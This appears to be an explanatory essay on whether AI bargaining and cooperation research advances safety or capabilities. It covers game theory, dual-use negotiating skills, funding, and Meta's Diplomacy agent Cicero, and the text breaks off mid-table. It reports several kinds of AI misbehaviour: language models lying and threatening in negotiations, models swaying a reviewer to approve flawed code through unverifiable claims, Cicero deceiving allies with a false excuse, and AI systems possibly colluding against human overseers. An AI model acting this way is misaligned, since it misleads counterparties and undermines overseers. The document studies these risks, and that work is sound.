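# Does research on AI bargaining advance safety or capabilities?

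## Bargaining research in AI and the meaning of capability spillover

In bargaining, parties can gain by agreeing but disagree about which agreement to make, as when a union and an employer negotiate wages or two states negotiate tariffs. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build systems that bargain, including agents for board games that depend on alliances, programs that negotiate contracts and, in recent years, language models (the systems behind chatbots) instructed to get a good price.

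Some of these researchers, and some of their funders, give safety as a reason for the work. AI agents that act for different people will have different goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, warns in *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, that failures of cooperation between such agents could be catastrophic in some settings. But it also warns that the abilities that make AI systems better at cooperating may make them more dangerous.

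### The kinds of work

Bargaining theory is the oldest strand. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what two people should each expect to gain when they can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. His idealised model assumed that both are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill, and know each other's preferences fully. Later theorists made the setting less idealised. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers and both lose something by delaying. Models with private information cover cases where one side does not know what the other would accept.

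Researchers now also use this theory to evaluate AI agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) worked out how perfectly rational parties would play a bargaining game between a buyer and a supplier, and compared nine language models with that standard across 9,840 negotiations.

Other researchers build agents for games. The best-known case is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private, unenforceable promises to one another and then all move at once. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation, cites work that uses language models to play Diplomacy, including Richelieu, a self-improving agent, and a software harness that lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiations.

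Programs that negotiate over prices are older than language models and still compete with them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in which nine language models joined a market of negotiators that run on fixed rules, search, optimisation and machine learning. Firms already use such agents. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has used agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

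Other research builds benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to score and rank models. For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) played 13 language models against one another in scenarios from business-school negotiation courses and collected 167 sessions with business students for comparison.

### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and a buyer values it at 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The surplus is the total gain from reaching an agreement rather than none, however the parties divide it. Here it is 100 − 40 = 60.

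At a price p the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p. Nash proved that a few general conditions single out one agreement, the one that maximises the product of the two gains. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four such conditions:

- No other agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- A symmetric situation gets a symmetric answer.
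- The units in which each side measures its gain make no difference.
- If some agreements turn out to be unavailable, but not the chosen one, the choice stands.

Here the product (p − 40) × (100 − p) peaks at a price of 70, where each side gains 30 and the product is 900. At a price of 85 the gains are 45 and 15, and the product falls to 675.

The even split assumes equal bargaining power. Kıbrıs also gives a weighted version, which raises each party's gain to an exponent representing its bargaining power, with the exponents adding up to one. A seller with weight w then gets a price of 40 + 60w, so a price of 85 corresponds to a seller with three quarters of the bargaining power. One possible source of bargaining power is patience, as in Rubinstein's model. If each round of delay reduces the seller's gain by 5% and the buyer's by 10%, and the seller makes the first offer, the price is about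 81. The surplus is 60 in all these cases.

Real negotiators rarely know the other side's true cost or value. The seller has a reason to overstate the cost and the buyer to understate the value, so some talks fail even though a deal would have benefited both sides. If talks succeed 70% of the time, the expected surplus is 0.7 × 60 = 42. If better negotiators raise the deal rate to 90%, the expected surplus rises to 54, which is 12 more for the two sides combined. Raising the price from 70 to 85 shifts 15 from the buyer to the seller without adding to the surplus.

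| Price | Deal rate | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| 70 | 90% | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| 85 | 90% | 40.5 | 13.5 | 54 |
| 85 | 70% | 31.5 | 10.5 | 42 |

Negotiation teachers call one skill value creation and the other value claiming. Zhu and colleagues follow them, measuring creation by the size of the "total pie" and claiming by each side's share of it. The distinction also explains why bargaining is a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Both want the sale to happen, but once it is certain, bargaining over the price is zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss.

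The second and fourth rows of the table show that one of the two skills can improve while the other gets worse. A seller who settles for 70 and closes 90% of deals expects to gain 27. A seller who holds out for 85 closes only 70% of deals but expects to gain 31.5. Scoring the seller by its own earnings would count this 4.5 increase as an improvement, even though the pair's combined expected gain falls by 12.

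Tests of language models show a similar tension between keeping more of each deal and closing deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro as a seller took 72.6% of the surplus in the deals it closed but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7%. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the buying agents that kept the most per deal were the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed. The tension is not inevitable, since OpenAI's o3 combined a high share with a high deal rate in the bilateral-trade tests.

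When a negotiation covers several items, the parties can also create value by trading what they care about less for what they care about more. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The pen is worth 1 unit to Jack and 10 to Bill. The whole trade leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5, with no money changing hands. Zhu and colleagues tested this skill with a negotiation over several terms of a job offer. Pairs of business students reached 87% of the maximum joint value on average, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96% and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%.

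Negotiators can also lose value by agreeing too slowly. The models in Liang and Xu's study agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds, where theory predicts 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about how delay reduces the surplus, this wasted 21% to 34% of what was attainable. A high deal rate is also not good in itself, because some deals should not happen. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations.

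Still, with deal rates this high, agreement alone no longer distinguishes one model from another. Among the agents in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) that closed at least 97% of the deals worth closing, scores for surplus captured ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Training can also target the surplus an agent captures. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent rewarded for both closing the deal and keeping as much of the surplus as possible. The trained agent earned a clearly higher reward than Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model that closed deals about as often, so most of its lead presumably came from claiming more of the surplus.

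### Capability, propensity and spillover

A system's capability is what it can do when directed to, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, a selling agent may be capable of inventing a convincing rival bidder, and its propensity to do so is how often it invents one without instructions. Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, compared with single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. xAI's models are presumably able to lie too, so the gap probably reflects a difference in propensity.

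Habit and skill are easy to confuse in bargaining results. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Since the buyer and seller were the same model, these gaps look more like habit than skill, though a model could be better at buying than at selling.

Capability spillover is an increase in AI ability that a safety project causes outside its stated aim. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the term "capability externalities" for much the same thing. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers human raters prefer and improves both safety and performance. They write that such externalities can arise because safety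 and ability are correlated in the system itself, or because developers reuse a safety advance to make a system fit for release. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, and ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

In the price example, suppose a project trains a selling agent to keep negotiations from breaking down, and the deal rate rises from 70% to 90%. That gain is the project's stated aim, so it is not spillover. If the agent also learns to push the price from 70 to 85, or gets better at planning in tasks unrelated to negotiation, those gains are spillover, but only if the project causes them. An ability that the next generation of models would have had anyway does not count.

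*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that systems may learn to coerce as a by-product of learning to cooperate. This is a specific reason to expect some spillover from bargaining research to be harmful, although spillover is not necessarily harmful in general.

### Differential progress

If safety research also raises capability, a funder needs a way to judge when the safety gain justifies the added capability. Differential progress means advancing protective work relative to work that raises risk. The Foundation's course illustrates it with fast cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends partly on which comes first.

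Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. They propose that it may be beneficial to delay or halt technologies that increase a given risk, and to favor defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. Their model case is low-emission technology, which societies have pushed ahead to limit climate change. The approach requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives, both of which the paper calls "sometimes viable". In a forum post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they trace the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and mention "differential progress" as a name they considered.

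The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted this principle for its own field. It started with a US$15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its stated aim is to fund research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit, meaning the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations. The aim was unchanged in June 2026, when its research director announced a new call for proposals with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA (Hammond (2026), in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

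Under the heading of differential progress, the Foundation says it wants significant progress on cooperative capabilities, which it defines as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". It contrasts these with dual-use capabilities, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a better understanding of other agents helps with both cooperation and deception.

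A higher deal rate seems to fit this definition of a cooperative capability, while a higher price does not. But surplus only loosely tracks social welfare, because it counts only the gains of the negotiating parties. Two sellers who agree to keep their prices high create a surplus for themselves at their customers' expense. The Foundation's course treats such cases as collusion, with the caveat that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between collusion and cooperation. Skill at claiming a share of the surplus also has defensible uses, because an agent that gives in to every demand is of little use to its owner and rewards whoever makes the demands.

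The Foundation also acknowledges in its course that it is not yet clear what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI. This leaves open whether bargaining research mostly improves AI agents' ability to reach good agreements or mostly makes whichever system gets the training a better strategist and persuader. It also leaves open how a funder could tell which before paying for a project.

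## Why skills for reaching agreement also serve coercion and deception

A funder who wants AI agents to reach more agreements, without making them better at threats and lies, needs skills that serve only the first purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that many exist, and its course describes "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" as dual-use. Four of these capabilities matter most in bargaining: making believable commitments, modelling other minds, punishing defectors and shaping how another agent learns. They differ in how far a designer could block the harmful uses while keeping the good ones.

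### Credible commitment

A commitment is credible if others have reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows why credible commitments help. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players end up with 1 each.

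Now suppose player A can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3.

In a second game, A and B both start with 5. A demands 4 from B and threatens to destroy all of B's 5 if B refuses, which would also use up 1 of A's own 5. Without commitment, the threat isn't credible, because after a refusal A would rather keep 5 than carry out the threat and be left with 4. If A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B gives in, because keeping 1 is better than keeping 0. A ends up with 9 and B with 1.

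The same device raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6 in the first game, but in the second it only moves 4 from B to A. A sensible adviser would tell B to give in. The default prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a model to ignore empty threats and give in to severe, credible ones. The paper is about one of the proposals known as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining meant to leave no side worse off.

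*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests a way to separate the two uses. Commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. The two games support this. Both players would sign the promise, since each gains 2 from it, but B would never sign the threat.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested consensual commitments on six language models. With no remedy in place, the models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. Of the four remedies tested, contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. A mediator is a third party to whom players can delegate their decision, and its plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the plan could be "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect". Delegating to this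 mediator is never worse than defecting, and it yields 3 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. Nobody has to take part, so the mediator gives neither player a way to threaten the other.

Consent is an imperfect safeguard, though, because people sign contracts under threat and a contract doesn't protect those who are not party to it. Courts provide a second safeguard for humans because they enforce promises more readily than threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that laws typically don't let people back up a threat by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. An AI agent that could bind itself by changing its own code, and prove to others that it had, could commit to a threat without a court.

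### Commitment races

In the threat game, B can defend against A by binding itself to refuse before A makes the threat. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B has not committed | B has committed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A commits to the threat | 9, 1 | 4, 0 |

A does better not to threaten if it sees that B has committed, but if A commits first, B does better to pay. Each therefore wants to commit before the other, and if both do so without seeing the other's move, 6 of the original 10 units are lost. This can happen even if A is not reckless, because A gains on average by threatening as long as it puts the chance that B has already committed below 80%.

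The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda calls this dynamic a commitment race and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each has a reason to be the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel. More transparency could help, because a country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device. It could also hurt, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel when the other driver can see it happen. According to the agenda, enforceable contracts have brought human societies large gains from trade, but the main costs of a greater ability to make commitments are still an open question.

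Better bargaining skill would not necessarily end such races. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even superintelligent agents could fail to agree if they hold to different rules about which offers are acceptable. An agent may have good reason to refuse unfair offers, because refusing makes the agent harder to exploit. But in the earlier example, where the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, an even split gives a price of 70, and a split that rewards the more patient seller gives about 81. If the seller is committed to refusing anything below 81 and the buyer anything above 70, there is no sale and they lose the whole surplus of 60.

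Torges thinks AI systems could pick up such rules from training, or from imitating people, without anyone intending it. The evidence comes from studies of people and is only suggestive. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, average offers from Western students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the total, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

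### Modelling other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want, believe and are likely to do. Agents need it to find good trades. A seller who knows that the buyer values the item at 100 knows not to ask 110, which would lose the sale. But the seller also knows that the buyer would accept 99, a price that leaves the buyer almost no gain.

Deception draws on the same knowledge. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models they had instructed to sway other models. They point out that a deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check and then keep a false story consistent. In one test, a model sought a reviewing model's approval for flawed code. It often got approval without contradicting the documents, and most of those approvals rested partly on claims about how the software would be deployed. The first model could not verify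 these claims, but the reviewing model repeated them as fact.

It is hard to see how a designer could separate the cooperative uses of these skills from the harmful ones inside the agent, since the harm lies in what the agent does with its knowledge. Even judging whether others are trustworthy, which looks more protective, is a skill that liars can use. Dafoe and his co-authors argue that an agent learning to communicate in a mixed-motive setting must learn both to recognise honesty and to sound honest, and a liar needs both too. The alternatives they suggest in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* are mostly outside the agent: trusted mediators, reputation systems, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. These make honest disclosure easier without improving anyone's ability to lie.

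They also think that cheap talk (messages with nothing to back them up) may favour cooperation, because a listener can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. This only protects listeners who notice they are being misled. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, models usually ignored threats but were swayed by false claims.

Persuasion itself may be easier to separate from lying. When the researchers told some models to persuade without making anything up, 57% of conversations in the tests with a reviewing model still contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when models weren't told to persuade. But leaving out the conversations that broke the instructions barely changed the increase in approvals, which was 18 percentage points instead of 19. Honest persuasion apparently worked about as well, although leaving out conversations after the fact makes the comparison less reliable.

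### Punishing defectors

Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet repeatedly, and each will defect forever once the other has defected. A player who defects gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the chance of another round is 50% or more. The threat of punishment alone sustains cooperation here, whether or not the players like each other.

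The Cooperative AI Foundation's course makes the same point about social norms. Norms only work if someone can penalize those who break them, but an agent that can penalize others can also use that ability to extort them.

A fairly natural line separates the two kinds of punishment. In the repeated game, punishment means withdrawing cooperation, which leaves the defector with 1 per round, as if the players had never cooperated. In the threat game, it takes B from 5 to 0, far below what B would have had without A. A designer could allow an agent to withdraw benefits but forbid it to destroy what others already have.

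This line is blurry in practice, because cutting someone off from an essential service can be as coercive as damaging their property. Withdrawal also works less well in larger groups, where a wronged player may never meet the offender again. When Tewolde and colleagues rematched their models with new partners each round and showed them the partners' past behaviour, the models cooperated far less than with a fixed partner. Groups can try to fix this by having third parties punish offenders, but punishers have to give something up, so some members will leave it to others. The group may then need to punish those who fail to punish. By then its members need considerable skill at making others worse off, and the norms they enforce may be bad.

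### Shaping how another agent learns

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave £10,000 to a project at University College London that tested existing opponent-shaping methods against new learners and in new environments. The stated rationale was that an agent can guide its opponents' learning away from outcomes that are bad for everyone. The foundation has also given £166,370 to help set up a lab at the University of Oxford that studies, among other things, how agents can influence the learning of others "so as to cooperate more effectively".

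The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows both the appeal and the problem. Suppose one player, the shaper, always copies the other player's previous move. If the other player learns by trying different strategies, it will find that steady cooperation earns the highest score, and both will get 3 points per round.

If the shaper instead returns cooperation only 60% of the time, but still answers every defection with a defection, steady cooperation earns the learner 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round. That is less than before but more than the learner would earn by always defecting (1) or alternating (1.7), so it still learns to cooperate. The shaper then earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round.

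Both shapers use the same method to teach the learner to cooperate, and they differ only in how often they cooperate in return, 100% or 60% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at how often the learner cooperates would not notice any difference. Of the four skills, this one seems the hardest to separate from its exploitative use. In a toy game, an evaluator can at least compare the two payoffs to see who is being exploited, but in a complicated environment it may be unclear what a fair share would have been.

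### When cooperation itself does the harm

A party can use a cooperative skill against the other party, but parties can also cooperate well with each other and harm outsiders.

Two sellers who collude to keep prices high, as in the earlier example, also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting means undercutting the rival. The binding promise that looked attractive earlier also holds their cartel together, and punishment helps by deterring price cuts.

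Dafoe and his co-authors cite economists and legal scholars who argue that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even if firms never communicate. They also mention students who share answers in an exam and peer reviewers who ask for payment in return for a good review. Societies forbid these kinds of cooperation because they undermine useful competition or independent judgment.

Collusion against human overseers is the more worrying case for AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cooperative AI systems will join forces to restrain a power-seeking one, but systems able to do this could also collude against the people supervising them. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a benchmark meant to spur progress in cooperative capabilities, concedes that it "remains unclear" how to build these capabilities into AI systems while avoiding such collusion.

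### Whether the benefits outweigh the harms

A skill with harmful uses can still be worth spreading. Dafoe and his co-authors hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to make the world better off. One of their arguments is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, for example, neither gains much on the other. They also point to history, where larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones.

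The cancelling argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* acknowledges. For destructive threats, the argument relies on deterrence, and the paper's example is that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction. Torges is less reassured by this history, because both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to one. The threat game also gives a reason to doubt the argument. When both players can commit, their abilities cancel if B commits first and A sees it, but if both commit at once, the result is the worst in the table.

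The hypothesis also covers only increases that are widely shared. A research project may well improve one company's agent first, leaving that agent's counterparties to face a better negotiator without better defences. The course adds that a misaligned system with strong influence over others would be much more dangerous than one without it. These arguments concern who gets the skill and when, so they don't justify opposing all research on cooperation, but they do mean that a funder cannot use the hypothesis to justify all such research.

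### Improving propensities instead

If the skills for reaching agreement are so hard to separate from those for coercion and deception, researchers could leave the skills alone and work on what agents are inclined to do. An agent that can make threats but never does is not very dangerous.

This reply holds well for restraint. *coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, a forum post from August 2026, describes tests in which one AI system managed another that would not comply. Anthropic's models never escalated to threats, while every other developer's models did. Acting as manager also made the models more likely to suspect a test, so their behaviour in real use could differ. Smith and colleagues found something similar even though they had instructed their models to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed a threat in 4 of 2,240 runs. In another test, it was among the most effective models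 at persuading a fellow research agent to change direction. So a model can apparently be good at persuasion and still almost never threaten.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that capable models withheld help even when helping would neither benefit nor harm them. Simple interventions improved the results. Work on propensities should be most useful in cases like this, where models are able to help but not inclined to.

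Promise-keeping is different because the propensity is useful only if an agent also has certain capabilities. The agent must know its limits well enough to avoid promising what it cannot deliver, and it must be able to convince others that it will keep its word. Suppose A promises to cooperate if B does, and B thinks A is either honest or a liar who will defect regardless. If B puts the chance that A is honest at p, B can expect 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so B cooperates only if p is above one third. An honest A that cannot raise p above one third gets 1, as if it had made no promise, whereas a liar that can do so gets 5. Making honest agents more believable is therefore safety work, but unless the method works only for honest agents, it helps liars just as much.

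Good propensities may also not last under competition. Tewolde and colleagues note that instructing or fine-tuning a model to cooperate relies on well-meaning users and developers, and that agents that learn independently in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Some of the cooperation seen in weaker models may have been due to incompetence. The Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that an agent too unskilled to pursue its goals can look cooperative, which gives false reassurance about its successors.

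Propensity work therefore covers only part of the problem. Developers who want to can use it to train their agents not to threaten or lie, but it cannot by itself make strangers believe those agents' promises.

### The Uppsala project on coercive capabilities

The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a description of research it wants to fund, that definitions and metrics separating desirable from undesirable uses of a capability would be especially valuable. It awarded 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities and model the risks at different levels of those capabilities. The grant summary cites the dual-use problem as the reason for the work, since some of the abilities behind coercion also make commitments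 more credible.

The clearest related result is *Inter-Agent Influence*, which Hatz co-authored with researchers from the Foundation and elsewhere. Its acknowledgements do not mention the grant, so only her authorship and the shared subject connect the two. Smith and colleagues define persuasion as changing a target's behaviour through arguments or framing, deception as changing it through false information, and coercion as changing it by threatening and imposing costs. They measured each in five simulated workplaces.

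Their scheduling test comes closest to bargaining. Two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and the researchers told one agent to use a particular method to get its preferred slot. Without such an instruction, that agent got the slot in 2.7% of runs.

| Method | Got the preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

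Coercive agents often got their way but caused many negotiations to fail, which left both sides worse off. Their 44.7% failure rate is probably too high, because they had fewer turns in which to agree. Deceptive agents won more often and failed to reach a deal far less often. An agent trained only on its own results in such a setting would be rewarded for lying.

In the three tests where a model sought approval from a reviewer, instructing the model to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, while instructing it to coerce raised the rate by only 6. Threats may not explain even that small increase. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened in these tests and won approval 18% of the time, as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its conversations. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Reviewers may have been swayed only by the accompanying arguments,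 or they may have yielded to the threats and used the arguments to save face.

This is a start at measuring coercive capability, but the figure of 6 points mixes ability with willingness, because some models refused to coerce at all. The paper's stated contributions are definitions, test environments and results, but not a model of how risk grows with coercive ability, which was the grant's other aim. The experiments also cover only undue influence. Researchers would have to test the same models on making honest commitments credible to find out whether the models that are good at coercion are also good at cooperation.

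## What Diplomacy-playing agents advanced

Winning at Diplomacy takes both reliable promises and well-timed betrayals, so researchers have long used the game to study how AI agents cooperate and compete at once. The best-known agent is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. Its designers described it as largely honest and helpful, while critics have called it an expert liar. For a funder, it matters more which of Cicero's abilities were new. Greater trustworthiness would clearly improve safety, whereas better planning or more fluent conversation would help an agent pursue any aim.

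### How the game works

In Diplomacy, each player runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately and then submit orders for all their armies and fleets. A unit can support another unit's move, even if the two belong to different players. Since equal forces block each other, players can rarely advance without help, so they rely heavily on promises that nobody can enforce.

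Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, each player's share of the score was then proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. A player therefore gains a lot by outgrowing an ally, which gives allies a reason to turn on each other eventually.

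The need for allies also makes the game harder for AI than chess. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can become very strong through self-play, playing against copies of itself and learning from who wins. With enough computing power, this should lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate. A self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, because it didn't play the way human allies expect. Cicero therefore had to plan well without straying too far from how people play.

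### Cicero's planner

Cicero started from a model that imitates people. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model estimates how likely a human player would be to make each possible move. Call these probabilities τ. Imitation alone was unreliable, so a planning algorithm then adjusted the estimates, on the assumption that each player wants to do well but also behaves roughly like a person. For each player, the algorithm looks for the probabilities π that maximise

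U(π) = u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term, u(π), is the player's expected result given what the others are likely to do. The second term penalises unusual behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and τ are the same and grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose people in some position hold their border 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.05 more on the scale that u uses. With a large λ of 1, the algorithm predicts an attack 21% of the time, almost the same as plain imitation. The prediction rises to 40% with a λ of 0.05 and to 97% with a λ of 0.01. The algorithm repeats this calculation for all players, each time taking the others' updated probabilities into account.

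Cicero then chose its own move as the best response to these predictions. For this step Meta used a much weaker pull towards human behaviour, with λ at 0.003, which matters to the dispute about Cicero's honesty. Suppose Cicero has promised to hold, and the imitation model assigns a 99% probability to a player keeping that promise. The promise then adds 0.003 × ln(99), or about 0.014, to the value of holding compared with attacking. If u measures shares of the total score, Cicero would still favour a betrayal that gains more than 1.4% of the score. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, Cicero also did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its planning therefore gave little weight to keeping an ally's trust for its own sake.

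### Turning plans into messages

To generate messages, Meta fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. A model trained only to imitate these messages would produce text that sounds like a Diplomacy player but doesn't serve the agent's plan. The team therefore labelled each training message with an "intent", the moves that the message implied for its sender and recipient, and trained the model to write messages that fit a given intent.

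The labels came from a second model, which predicts moves from conversations. Lies would have spoiled its training, since a liar's moves don't match their words. Brown and colleagues therefore removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the next message was to be something like "you lied to me last turn".

During play, the planner supplied the intents. Cicero's own intent was the move it currently planned to make. The recipient's was the move that was best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly make. A typical message would therefore combine an honest statement of Cicero's current plan with a request that served Cicero. Expert players judged 93% of such messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent.

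Several filters then checked each message. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53% of candidate messages in tournament games. Another filter rejected messages that didn't match the intended moves. A third estimated how a message would change the other players' behaviour, and rejected it if that change would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. This was meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans, for example by telling a neighbour which territory it was about to attack.

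Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds. It averaged 25.8% of the score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Nobody told the opponents which games included an AI. Cicero was the first agent to reach human level in the full game, but its league score reflects the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the messages contributed.

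### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reviewed transcripts of Cicero's games and found behaviour that seems dishonest. In one game Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

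Park and colleagues point out that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and to keep it later. Cicero's design mostly addressed the first requirement, and only for the current turn. Its planner recalculated after every message, and Cicero played the latest plan when the turn ended. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about the future could be little more than a copy of what players usually say.

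Park and colleagues' label for the North Sea case, "premeditated deception", is somewhat doubtful because Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it probably had no long-term scheme to build up a false alliance. But they define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome, which doesn't require such a scheme. A more serious limitation is that they selected their examples and give no rate, so the transcripts can't show how often Cicero deceived other players.

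In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, reports that it usually stopped writing to players it planned to attack. Cicero would generate honest messages about the attack, and the filter would reject them all as strategically harmful. In the next round, Cicero would often apologise and claim falsely that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. According to Zijlstra, the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

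This is one person's recollection, but Cicero's design would lead us to expect it. Meta designed Cicero to base its messages on its current plan, and to choose both that plan and whether to stay silent by calculating what would help it win. An agent can meet this standard of honesty and still be an unreliable partner.

### Twenty-four games against people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides the rates that the transcripts lack. It reports 24 games in which two to four paid players faced copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of these games, though its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. It also averaged more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven countries, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

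To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's from its internal plans. A persuasion attempt counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. To detect broken commitments, the researchers used software to extract the moves a player had agreed to and compare them with the moves the player made.

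| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
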